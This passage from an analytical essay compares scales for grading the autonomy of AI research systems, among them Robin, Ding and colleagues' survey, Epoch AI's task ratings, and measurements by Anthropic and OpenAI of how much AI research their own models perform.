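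Robin's full profile, (1, 4, 2, 0, 3, 1, 1), has a maximum of 4, a minimum of 0 and a mean of about 1.7. Robin ranks with a machine that does everything if its level is the maximum, and with a laboratory that has no AI if its level is the minimum.

The maximum is useful to someone worried about unsupervised decisions, because one unsupervised stage may be enough to cause harm. The minimum is useful to someone who wants to know whether the project can run without staff. The mean gives a rough idea of how much of the project the machine handled, but it is the easiest of the three to manipulate. If a developer splits "forming hypotheses" into choosing a mechanism and choosing drugs, both rated 4, Robin's mean rises from 1.7 to 2.0 even though Robin hasn't changed. Using the mean also assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, and the definitions don't guarantee that.

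In their survey of research agents, Ding and colleagues place each system in the column for its highest level and in the row of every stage it automates. A system that reaches L4 because of its experiments will also appear as L4 in the row for writing, even if it needed more help there. They separately code who chooses the next action, who judges the evidence and whether the system runs experiments without approval for each step, so readers can recover some of the lost detail from those codes.

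Other scales define each level by several abilities at once. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) sorts agents into four levels by their proficiency in hypotheses, experiments and reasoning. At Level 1, scientists set the hypotheses, and at Level 2, scientists and agents refine them jointly. This works for an agent that improves in all three areas at a similar pace. It fits Robin less well, because Robin went beyond Level 2 in forming hypotheses but performed no experiments.

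### One scale of roles, several roles in Robin

Perhaps a better single scale would be based on the human's role instead of on stages. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose such a scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and each of their five levels corresponds to a role for the user. The people in Robin's project had something like all five roles.

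| Level and role | What the user does | Closest match in Robin's project |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for particular tasks | People uploaded each dataset and requested a type of analysis |
| L2, collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can change what the agent produces | People replaced the proposed test material with beads and did the bench work |
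| L3, consultant | Contributes expertise and preferences when the agent asks | Experts compared drug proposals, though before the run |
| L4, approver | Signs off on important actions and removes obstacles | People took the top five candidates from the ranked list |
| L5, observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off | The preprint describes no human input between naming the disease and ranking the drugs |

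The "collaborator" level fits Robin imperfectly. In Feng and colleagues' example, the user keeps some tasks because they prefer doing them or are better at them. Robin's users did the bench work because Robin could not.

The scale is easier to apply to an agent with one task and one user. Feng and colleagues list The AI Scientist, which writes machine-learning papers, as an example of L5, based on its public release as of June 2025. They also allow the user to be another AI agent. Robin is Finch's user when it sends Finch data to analyse, so Finch could have one level in relation to Robin and another in relation to the scientists who write its prompts. Grading each relationship separately would describe the project better, but it would again produce a profile instead of a single level.

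### Is autonomy a design choice?

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, meaning how well it performs. For example, a developer could require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a simple program that can only use a calculator run unsupervised in the background all day.

They illustrate this with an imaginary agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level. A user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At L1, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when asked. At L3, the agent drafts a plan and revises it after hearing the user's objections. At L4, it follows its own plan and interrupts the user only for things like a password or approval of the report's format. At L5, it delivers a finished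 report, and the user's only control is an off switch.

The claim is right about much of Robin's work. Its developers could have made Finch ask for approval before each calculation or let it run without an expert's prompt, although the results might have been worse. Robin's agents could originally choose which tool to use next, but in the experiments they almost always chose the same order, so the developers switched to a fixed sequence to make the system more stable. The software could then make fewer choices, but Robin's autonomy stayed the same by Feng and colleagues' definition because the users' involvement had not changed.

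But the machine's capability at each stage limits how high a level the developer can choose. No setting in Robin's software would have made it grow cells. Feng and colleagues accept that capability may influence autonomy, so this limits their claim more than it refutes it.

A low level in a profile can therefore mean either that the machine couldn't do more or that people decided it shouldn't. Nature Asia reports that the teams behind Robin and Google's Co-Scientist, a similar system, both emphasised that a scientist would always be in the loop. A laboratory robot could replace human bench work, but it wouldn't remove a human review the developers wanted to keep. Anyone forecasting how fast research will be automated needs to know which human steps are there by choice.

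The distinction is less clear in the "assisted evaluation" that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as L5 if it reaches the required score on all the main ones. If it fails, a user gives it more help each round until it passes them all. Its level depends on how much help it needed. A more capable model with the same controls would need less help and earn a higher level, so the test partly measures capability.

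This procedure also in effect gives an agent the lowest level it receives on any task. An agent that passes six tasks alone but needs its user to plan the seventh would end up at L1. The authors want an outside body to certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and the rule is a cautious choice for that purpose. It would be a poor summary of Robin, because the bench work would determine the level and the hypotheses would not affect it.

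To show how much a human step should count, Feng and colleagues also compare an L5 agent that earns money alone with an L4 agent that first needs a simple approval from its user. They argue that the two agents pose similar risks despite their different levels, because the approval is so easy to give. In Robin's project, taking the top five drugs from a ranked list may have involved little more thought than such an approval, while redesigning the test around different beads probably took more.

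### King's case for one framework

King, who wants a single six-level scale, has a good reply to this. He writes that progress should be described with "one autonomy framework, not several overlapping stage systems". The existing ladders already disagree about A-Lab and The AI Scientist. If every laboratory published a profile with its own stages and level definitions, comparisons would become even harder. Readers would have to learn a new scheme for each paper, and developers could divide the stages to make their system look better.

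A ladder also lets people make definite claims. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe one with three steps, "tool", "analyst" and "scientist". In their view, its practical value is that people can place a system or a planned milestone on a specific step instead of claiming autonomy wholesale. A funder can ask for a Level 3 laboratory by 2028 and check whether it got one, whereas a contract based on seven separate numbers would be much harder to write.

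King wants capability, reliability and scientific significance reported separately, so he never meant a label such as "Level 3" to show how often a machine is wrong. He also rejects a single overall score for an AI scientist, because it could hide, for example, that a capable system is unsafe. He asks for a capability profile with stated operating limits.

King's best answer to the argument from scattered human steps is that some steps matter more than others. He would assign a level from a record of what people actually did, classifying each intervention by its scientific significance, so replacing a reagent bottle would count for less than supplying the decisive idea. On this view, a long list of human steps may make a system look less autonomous than it is. Robin's users spent days on bench work, but many trained biologists could have done that work, and Robin proposed testing ripasudil.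 By the same principle, a system would not earn a high level if experts quietly repaired its reasoning.

This reply answers much of the objection. It separates autonomy from quality and explains why some human steps should hardly count. It also gives a reason to choose some weights over others, which the comparison between the robot laboratory and the drug finder lacked. If ideas matter more than bench work, the drug finder is more autonomous than the robot laboratory.

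But King's own levels appear to rank these systems the other way round. The robot laboratory fits his Level 3 because it runs a closed loop, while the drug finder fits Level 2 because people have to carry its ideas and results from one step to the next. Robin would be at Level 2 for the same reason. King doesn't assign it a level, but he says it lacks a fully automated loop for physical experiments.

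King could defend this ranking. He holds that "any break in that loop returns the system to the status of a tool", since a machine that can't act on its ideas can't learn from the results without help. That principle is reasonable, but it works like the minimum rule, because one missing stage lowers the level of the whole system. Weighting interventions by significance works more like a weighted mean. The two principles give the same level to a system that is strong or weak throughout, but different levels to Robin. Neither his roadmap nor his discussion of evaluation gives a rule for turning the record of interventions into a level when the two principles conflict.

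A committee could settle this by adopting one of the principles, and everyone would then give Robin the same level. That level still wouldn't show what kind of help Robin needs. Suppose two systems are both at Level 2, but one needs people to grow cells and the other needs people to think of hypotheses. A laboratory would have to hire technicians for the first and experienced scientists for the second. An investigator tracing a wrong result would also start in a different place for each system.

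King's proposed record would contain this information, because it lists who selected the problem, supplied the key hypothesis, designed the experiment, resolved failures, chose the analysis, interpreted the result and formulated the claim. These seven entries are close to an autonomy profile. If developers published them next to the level, King could keep his single framework, and readers who preferred different weights could work out a different ranking.

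## Scales that grade each research stage separately

Grading each entry in King's record of who contributed what would turn it into an autonomy profile. Researchers who study how people work with machines also started with a single scale, but they were grading functions separately long before scientists borrowed the driving levels.

### From ten levels to four functions

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described a ten-level scale for how a person and a computer share a decision. At Level 1 the computer gives no help. At Level 5 it proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. At Level 10 it decides and acts alone, ignoring the person. The scale is clear about who makes the final decision, but much less clear about who collects and interprets the information.

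In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) graded four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. If a hospital monitor measures a patient's heartbeat and flags a dangerous rhythm, but a doctor chooses the treatment and a nurse gives it, the first two functions are automatic and the last two are manual. A pump that delivers a dose the doctor chose automates only the last function. A single automation level for each machine would not show that the two machines automate different functions.

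The model is meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. Because automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it, Parasuraman and colleagues would judge a design first by its effect on the people who remain, including their workload, their awareness of the situation, their complacency and any loss of skill. Reliability and the consequences of a wrong action come second. Loss of skill matters in research too. Specialists who could analyse X-ray patterns by hand found the powders that A-Lab had misidentified, and a field that left all such analysis to software might eventually have few people able to do it.

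The four functions fit one cycle of a closed-loop laboratory well, since each cycle consists of measuring, analysing, choosing the next experiment and running it. None of them clearly covers choosing a research question or writing up the findings, so a scale for whole projects needs more stages.

Scales that grade each stage separately have critics too. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to Kaber, another human-factors researcher, agreed with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, in which case their predictions fail to match what people do in control rooms and similar workplaces. A profile can therefore list accurately who does what and still be a poor guide to how well the people and the machine will work together.

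### The military case against levels

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended that the Department of Defense abandon levels of autonomy. The task force was studying drones and other uncrewed vehicles. It had reviewed many studies of autonomy levels that the department had paid for and concluded that they did little to help designers.

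One reason was that a vehicle doesn't stay at one level. It performs several functions at once, and people may control some while the computer controls others. The division can also change during a mission. For example, a drone might take off by itself, follow a person's instructions over the target and land by itself. The task force concluded that a system can be at more than one level at the same time.

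The task force also thought that engineers had misread Sheridan's levels. He had meant them as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given time, but the military services had turned them into a roadmap, with each level as a milestone. Programmes then aimed to give the computer more functions instead of looking for the best combination of human and machine abilities. The task force blamed this approach for brittle designs that needed extra people whenever something unexpected happened. It reported that 170 people might support a single combat air patrol. Data from the Predator drone had increased the number of analysts by 30%, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot.

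Finally, the task force worried that a scale ending in full autonomy encouraged commanders to imagine computers acting without limits. It wrote that there are no fully autonomous systems, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers".

The Defense Science Board proposed replacing the levels with a framework in which designers would record who performs each function at three ranks (the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander) and in each phase of the mission. Designers would also state the trade-offs they made. For example, software tuned to perform perfectly in expected conditions may perform badly in unexpected ones.

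The staffing figures are weaker evidence against levels than they look. The task force didn't compare programmes with and without levels, so it couldn't show how much of the extra staffing the levels caused. It also named urgent wartime deployment as a cause. But the argument that several levels can apply at once doesn't depend on those figures, and it applies to any research project in which software analyses one experiment while a person designs the next.

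### Twenty-four research systems on one map

Ding and colleagues combined research stages with autonomy levels in their August 2026 survey of research agents. Their searches produced 125 distinct records. They rejected 90, many because a search for autonomous agents had turned up papers on autonomous driving. They coded 26 of the remaining 35: 24 working systems, one study and one position paper.

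One person read each paper in full, along with its appendices and any released code. The coder recorded which research stages the system performed, its autonomy level, how its developers evaluated it, what they released, where people entered the process, how anyone checked that the results were new, and whether the developers disclosed how they had selected the results they reported. Five questions guided the choice of level:

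- Initiative: who selects the problem or the next action?
- Judgment: who decides whether a result is new, valid and well supported?
- Execution: does the system run experiments without approval for each step?
- Iteration: does it revise its hypotheses in response to results?
- Accountability: do the developers disclose the records of its runs and the human interventions?

| Level | What the system does | Working systems |
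|---|---|---|
| L0 | Assists a person | 0 |
| L1 | Searches and writes code while a person directs it | 0 |
| L2 | Completes one limited stage alone | 5 |
| L3 | Links several stages, from idea to report | 10 |
| L4 | Uses its results to determine its next step | 9 |
| L5 | Does open-ended research | Left off the map as an aspiration |

The map then counts how many systems at each level perform each of ten stages.

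| Stage | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding ideas | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Reviewing literature | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Forming hypotheses | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Designing experiments | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Coding | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Running experiments | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Analysing | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Writing | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Reviewing the work | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Repeating the loop | 0 | 2 | 9 |

All nine L4 systems run experiments and analyse the results, but only four find research ideas and only four write papers. Most L4 systems are therefore not complete artificial scientists, and several are narrow programs that search for equations or better materials.

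The table puts each system at its highest overall level in every stage it performs, so it doesn't show how a system's autonomy varies between stages. The 4 in the writing row means only that four systems with a closed loop also write.

Grading each stage again wouldn't solve this, because the levels describe whole systems. L3 means a system links several stages, which a single stage can't do. L4 means results change the next step, which makes sense for a series of experiments but hardly for a manuscript. The map is a single scale of levels plus a list of the stages each system covers.

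In *A Survey of AI Scientists*, Tie, Zhou and Sun (2025) marked which of six stages each work covers but assigned no levels, so readers can't mistake coverage for independence. They concluded that most systems do well at two or three stages. Two of the six stages are scientific writing and paper generation, but neither analysis nor checking has its own stage, so a system that writes well could look broader than one that checks its results carefully.

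The levels are also a poor guide to how much people take part. Ding and colleagues found a human entry point in 21 of the 24 systems, such as choosing the topic, supplying a template or approving steps. The other three run on their own once someone starts them, yet two of them are at L2 because they only review papers. CAMEO, a materials-research system from 2020, is at L4 even though people could intervene at individual steps. Ding and colleagues describe the levels as coarse labels. In their reliability check, a second person coded ten of the systems from their abstracts alone, and the two coders agreed on the level in only half the cases.

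### What the nine closed loops do

Of the nine systems at L4, seven have what Ding and colleagues call mechanical loops, one has a loop that only its developers vouch for, and one has outside validation. A loop is mechanical if the system's own measure of success triggers the next step. The AI Scientist, for example, runs an experiment, reads a number from the results and plans again. Its successor, AI Scientist-v2, scores many branching lines of experiment and pursues the promising ones. Repeating the loop won't reveal whether the score is a poor measure of scientific validity.

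A loop has outside validation if something independent of the system, such as a physical measurement, decides whether a result changes the next hypothesis. CAMEO met this criterion because each laboratory measurement determined which experiment came next. MASTER, a newer materials system, did not, because it optimised a computed score and a human expert read the results only after the run. ChatBattery came closer because chemists made one of its proposed battery materials, but the laboratory work only confirmed the final candidate rather than guiding each round. Ding and colleagues placed ChatBattery at L3.

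CAMEO was built before research agents used large language models, so the survey contains no newer system with a validated loop. This is a useful warning about agents that work entirely on computers, but one in nine is not an estimate for science as a whole, because Ding and colleagues concentrated on computational research and added CAMEO by hand for contrast. They discussed physical laboratories such as A-Lab and the Liverpool mobile chemist but did not code them. The Liverpool robot also used physical measurements to choose its next experiments, so a sample of self-driving laboratories would probably contain many more loops like CAMEO's.

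Ding and colleagues apply the label "mechanical" to the signal that drives the loop, not to the quality of the system, so a mechanical system isn't necessarily wrong. An agent that improves a program's speed, for example, can rely on a clock. Readers need to know what the signal is and whether they can repeat the run, but the survey found that such information was often missing. Developers released code for 20 of the 24 systems, but they released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result for only nine. They also reported some check of novelty for only nine.

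### What authors report about their own papers

A conference in October 2025 produced something closer to true profiles. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) describes the online meeting, organised mainly by Stanford University researchers. An AI system had to be each paper's main author, and AI systems also reviewed the papers. Most journals and conferences do not allow AI authors. The organisers argued that this ban encourages researchers to hide what AI did, so they required a public account of it.

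Authors filled in a checklist that had a separate grade for each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and implementing the experiments, analysing and interpreting the data, and writing. The scale has four grades, from work done almost entirely by people to work done almost entirely by AI. The two middle grades differ in whether people or AI did more. Authors also explained each grade in words.

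The explanations show that the division of work between people and AI varied widely between papers at a single conference. For *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025), which tested whether AI models can read distorted text that people find legible, a human researcher posed the question and drew the central conclusions, while AI did much of the coding. For *LECTOR* (2025), on scheduling revision for learners, people supplied a direction and some existing papers, and AI did nearly everything else. People's remaining tasks included deleting leftover instructions from the checklist. For *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025), AI proposed the ideas and a person approved or rejected them.

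In that last case, grading by share of the work can understate the person's influence. AI did almost all the hypothesis development, but the person could veto any idea. Rejecting nine ideas and approving the tenth takes little effort, yet it may decide what the whole paper is about.

The stages are also broad. The checklist's hypothesis development stage includes how the authors came to their topic and question, so a system that chose its own topic could get the same grade as one that refined somebody else's. Designing and implementing also share a grade. For the drug-finding system Robin, that grade would combine the tests it proposed in outline with the lab work, all of which people did.

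Authors graded their own papers and had reasons to misstate the AI's part. A researcher may understate it at an ordinary journal, but had reason to overstate it at Agents4Science, which expected the AI to be the equivalent of a sole first author and to do the core work, including coding and writing. Still, the checklist allows comparisons that a single level can't. The organisers' paper, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), reports the grades by stage for all submissions and for the accepted ones, so a reader can look for the stages at which successful papers had more human help.

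Some authors now divide research much more finely when they report AI use. The AI use statement in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) covers 28 activities. The researchers used AI for 18, including refining hypotheses, interpreting results and formatting references. They did not use it for three, such as proposing a title, and the other seven did not apply. The statement doesn't record how much the AI did in each activity, so an AI that polished one hypothesis and an AI that invented all of them would both count as "used". Grades for single tasks exist, such as the ratings from AL0 to AL5 for AI research work, but a statement with 28 grades would take much longer to fill in and check.

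### Rating the robots and the software

A simpler split may be enough for laboratories with robots. For example, Tobias and Wahab's second scale, taken from a review by Tom and colleagues, rates hardware and software separately.

The hardware rating depends on how much of the physical work machines do. At a rating of 0, people perform the experiments. At 1, machines perform isolated tasks, and at 2, they perform several in a row as a workflow. At 3, people only restock, reset and maintain the laboratory.

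The software rating depends on who defines the search space and who selects the experiments. At a rating of 0, people do both. At 1, the computer selects the experiments for one cycle, and at 2, it does so over repeated cycles in a closed loop. At 3, it also defines the search space. Few other scales grade the machine's freedom to change the limits of its work.

A grid turns the two ratings into an overall level:

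| Software rating | Hardware 0 | Hardware 1 | Hardware 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| 2 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |

In this part of the grid, the level is the sum of the two ratings. Level 5 is stricter and requires both to be 3.

Adding the ratings together hides which stages are automated. A laboratory whose robots carry out a whole workflow planned by humans is at Level 2, and so is one where a computer chooses each round of experiments but people do all the lab work by hand.

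Real laboratories can be stronger in hardware or in software. At Liverpool, a system newer than the mobile chemist used three robots to grow crystals, prepare samples and scan them with X-rays, but its developers ran only one cycle to show that it worked. On a 2022 platform for improving a chemical reaction, a learning algorithm predicted yields while people dispensed the liquids, loaded the vials and analysed the products.

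The sum also treats a point for hardware as equal to a point for software. Tobias and Wahab argue that software matters more for scientific progress, because laboratory robots almost never do anything a person couldn't do, while the choice of experiments determines what anyone learns. Their argument is persuasive when a few well-chosen experiments would settle a question, but weaker when the answer depends on trying hundreds of combinations, as the Liverpool mobile chemist did in eight days. Publishing the two ratings without the sum would let readers decide which matters more.

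### Independence and importance in mathematics

A hardware rating has no use in mathematics, where software can do the whole job. Google DeepMind's 2026 proposal for mathematics instead rates how autonomously AI produced a result separately from how significant the result is.

Autonomy and significance are easy to confuse. An AI that solves an open problem by itself may not have done anything important, since many problems are open because nobody has tried them. A program that proved a thousand minor inequalities without help would rate high for autonomy and low for significance. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would rate the opposite way if it holds up, since he steered the work himself.

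Significance is harder to rate promptly than autonomy. A proof can settle a famous question and still teach mathematicians little, as several said of the Navier–Stokes manuscript, and its methods may turn out to matter years later. Rating significance separately from autonomy also doesn't divide the research into stages, so a single autonomy rating for the Navier–Stokes proof would have to cover both the choice of the problem and the sub-questions.

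### Robin on two scales

Ding and colleagues mention Robin among agents that test their ideas in a physical laboratory, but they don't give it a level.

By their definitions, Robin is at least at L3, because it linked several stages. There is also a good case for L4, because physical measurements from the first round of drug tests influenced which drugs it proposed for the second. That is more than happened with ChatBattery. However, Robin could not run experiments at all, even with approval, and people chose which candidates to test. CAMEO's rating suggests that some human involvement at individual steps is acceptable. If Robin does qualify for L4, it would be a modern agent with outside validation, the kind of system that Ding and colleagues did not find in their sample.

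On the hardware and software scheme, Robin gets 0 for hardware. Its software should get at least a 2 if the two rounds of drug tests count as repeated cycles, and perhaps a 3, because Robin chose which disease mechanism and drugs to consider. A 2 for software puts Robin at Level 2 overall, and a 3 could raise it to Level 3 at most, since Level 4 requires at least a 2 for hardware.

| | Ding and colleagues' levels | Hardware and software ratings |
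|---|---|---|
| Robin's result | L3 or L4 | Hardware 0, software 2 or 3 |
| Overall position | At or just below the highest level on the map | Level 2, or Level 3 at most |
| Main reason | Laboratory results shaped its next proposals | People did all the physical work |
| What a reader would miss | How much people did to keep the loop going | Who chose the disease, wrote the analysis prompts and checked the data |

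The two overall levels for Robin's autonomy depend on different facts. The separate ratings, 0 for hardware and 2 or 3 for software, explain most of the difference between them.

The ratings would do little to help someone investigate why Robin's software and a human analyst calculated such different effects for the same drug. That person would need to know who prepared the data, who wrote the prompt and which steps each analysis included. The software rating covers only who defines the search space and who selects the experiments. The Agents4Science checklist would be more useful because it grades analysis separately and requires authors to explain in words what people and AI did.

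## Task-by-task grading inside AI companies

The Agents4Science checklist gives each paper four grades. Some AI companies now grade their own research much more finely, task by task, to learn how close AI is to developing its own successors. Two of them use the same list of tasks, from the research organisation Epoch AI.

### A list of more than sixty tasks

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) takes its name from a US database that describes about 1,000 jobs by their tasks and skills. Economists use O\*NET to estimate how AI might affect employment, but its descriptions are too broad for grading AI R&D task by task. In the entry closest to a researcher at a leading AI company, the first task is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers almost everything such a researcher does.

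Forecasters have mostly relied on things that are easier to measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. Epoch AI argues that these leave out much of a researcher's job, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success. Its researchers therefore compiled over sixty tasks from earlier literature and their own brainstorming, and grouped them into six categories:

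- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and testing models, operating the hardware and serving models to users.
- Analyse: experiments, models, how models behave once released, and other people's work.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, progress and decisions.

These categories roughly follow the usual stages of research, although checking has no category of its own, and Run includes keeping a commercial service working. Each category has subcategories, which contain the tasks. Run has three:

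- Monitoring runs means watching a model while it trains or takes a test, catching problems and getting the run back on course.
- Hardware operations means keeping large groups of computers healthy, busy and quick to recover from faults.
- Inference reliability means keeping the service stable when a trained model answers users' requests (*inference* is the running of a trained model).

The monitoring category includes tasks as specific as catching a potential problem when it arises. A training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so it matters whether a person or a machine notices that the model has stopped learning. An autonomy profile with one grade for "running experiments" would cover both this work and repairing computers.

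### What the ratings from 0 to 5 mean

Epoch AI rated each task from AL0 to AL5 (AL stands for "automation level") by how far it thought current AI automated the work. The right-hand column gives hypothetical examples involving a training run whose error rate suddenly rises.

| Rating | What AI contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | A researcher spots the rise and finds the cause |
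| AL1, marginal | Occasional convenience, such as looking something up, without changing how the work is done or who does it | The researcher asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2, assists | Real speed-ups or improvements in parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI plots the records and suggests causes, and the researcher checks each one and repairs the run |
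| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | AI searches the records and writes a repair, and the researcher chooses which cause to pursue and when to restart |
| AL4, leads | Most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output | Told to keep the run healthy, AI finds the cause and prepares a restart for the researcher to approve |
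| AL5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | AI repairs and restarts the run, and the researcher reads about it the next morning |

The ratings describe different human roles from the SAE levels with the same numbers. A person still supervises work at AL4 and may have to correct it. In that respect, AL4 is closer to SAE Level 2, where the driver still watches the road, than to SAE Level 4, where nobody has to supervise the feature inside its operating domain. Unlike SAE levels, the ratings describe what AI currently does, so a task can move from AL2 to AL3 when a better model comes out.

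A single task suits a numbered scale better than a whole project because it usually has one request, one result and only a few people. But at AL3 a person still has to combine the pieces, and someone also has to combine the tasks with one another. If that work isn't on the list of tasks, a company could rate every listed task highly and still depend on people to combine them.

### A quarter of the work at Anthropic

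In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs*, which introduced a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. The share of this work at AL4, the level at which Claude "leads", rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic drew on internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's own models assigned the ratings.

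More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Claude led 26% of the work (AL4), so between 64% and 74% was at AL3, where people still direct the work closely. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Claude "collaborates" on about 90% of the work, but that figure includes the 26% it leads. Raj's wording in *AI is now building AI*, "collaborates with humans or leads the work", is more accurate.

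The word "leads" can also be misunderstood. The leader of a research project usually decides what the project is about, but at AL4 a person makes the request and AI decides how to carry it out. Claude could lead the monitoring of every training run at Anthropic without choosing which models to train. Mint describes AL5 as including identifying the problem, which would make setting the direction part of the top rating. Epoch AI's own definition doesn't require that, since it covers any task that AI completes from end to end with little or no human help.

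The share of work that AI leads also depends on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose AI leads 50 routine checks that would each take a person ten minutes, while a researcher spends 80 hours deciding which model to train next. AI leads 98% of the tasks (50 of 51), but those tasks make up only about 9% of the time the work would take people (8 of 88 hours). Neither figure measures importance, and the decision about the next model may matter more than all the checks together.

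OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) shows how much the unit of measurement can matter. In September, the company sorted its coding agents' tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) into Epoch AI's categories. In January, most of the tokens went to writing code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. If companies weighted tasks by tokens, handing all their planning to AI would barely change the total.

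A threshold can also exaggerate a change. If much of Anthropic's work was just below AL4 in February, a moderate improvement in Claude would have moved a lot of it past the threshold. The rise from under 1% to 26% is so large that something important probably did change in how people at Anthropic work, but it doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as capable or that its share will keep growing at the same rate.

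### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI uses the same taxonomy to measure how often its agents complete their assigned work. It published the results by task in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The following rates come from Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

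| Task | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The gap between monitoring and launching training runs is a good argument for grading tasks separately. The agents succeed more than twice as often at one as at the other, even though both tasks often involve the same run on the same day. Success rates for broader groups of tasks obscure some of this variation. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October.

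Quick feedback may help explain the high rate for monitoring, because a failing run often shows up in the measurements within minutes. It can't be the whole explanation, since engineers can also test serving code quickly, and the agents do worst at writing it.

OpenAI's success rates can't be compared with Anthropic's automation levels, although both companies began with Epoch AI's list. A success rate doesn't measure how independently an agent works. An agent that monitors runs successfully 79% of the time may work alone, or a researcher may read every report it writes.

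OpenAI explained in September how it had estimated success. An *agentic classifier*, an AI agent that examines records and sorts them, judged whether other agents had completed their tasks. OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find a definite outcome. It also left out points on its graph with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. If OpenAI used the same method for its November estimates, an AI agent also judged those successes.

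Excluding the uncertain cases could change the success rate considerably. Suppose an agent works on 100 tasks, of which 40 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain. The reported success rate is 40 ÷ 60, or 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Uncertain outcomes are probably more common in open-ended research than in debugging, because a program that still crashes is easier to recognise than a poorly chosen experiment. The estimates are therefore likely to be least reliable for the work that would tell us most about whether AI can do research.

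A task could also count as a success if people had intervened. In the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. TechRadar describes the November rates as tasks completed without human intervention. If that is right, the November standard is stricter, and the two sets of figures can't be joined into one trend line.

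### When researchers choose what to delegate

In the November figures, the estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. As Infobae reports, OpenAI warned that part of the improvement might come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate.

In principle, such changes could account for all of it. Suppose agents always succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never improve. If 26% of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate is

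0.26 × 60% + 0.74 × 10% = 23%

If researchers learn which tasks suit the agents, and the easy share rises to 72%, the rate becomes

0.72 × 60% + 0.28 × 10% = 46%

Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove this problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

The mix could also have shifted toward harder tasks. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. If tasks also became harder within each length band, the rates understate the agents' improvement. Easier tasks probably don't explain all of a doubling in seven months, particularly as the models also improved during that time. To measure how much the agents improved, OpenAI could have each new model attempt a fixed set of past tasks under the same conditions.

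### Nine contributors rate their own project

A smaller exercise outside the large American companies produced similarly uneven results. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) describes a language model for mathematics and web search built by two Chinese institutes. Researchers directed AI agents throughout the project, from preparing data to deploying the model. The agents shared a collection of tested scripts and debugging experience, so each could use what people and other agents had already worked out.

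Nine core contributors then rated how autonomously AI had worked. They gave higher ratings to experimentation, monitoring and deployment than to the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithms, which depended more on human judgment. According to the paper's abstract, groups of agents "autonomously manage" the computer cluster, data curation and quick diagnostic tests. A reader who saw only that phrase might assign the whole project a high autonomy level and miss how much people did to design the model.

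Ratings from nine people who worked on one small model can't show how AI research goes in general. The raters were also judging a way of working that their own paper promotes. Still, they gave low ratings to some of the most important intellectual work, which would be surprising if they only wanted to impress readers. Monitoring also scores well at OpenAI, which measured success rather than autonomy, so the two results support each other to some extent.

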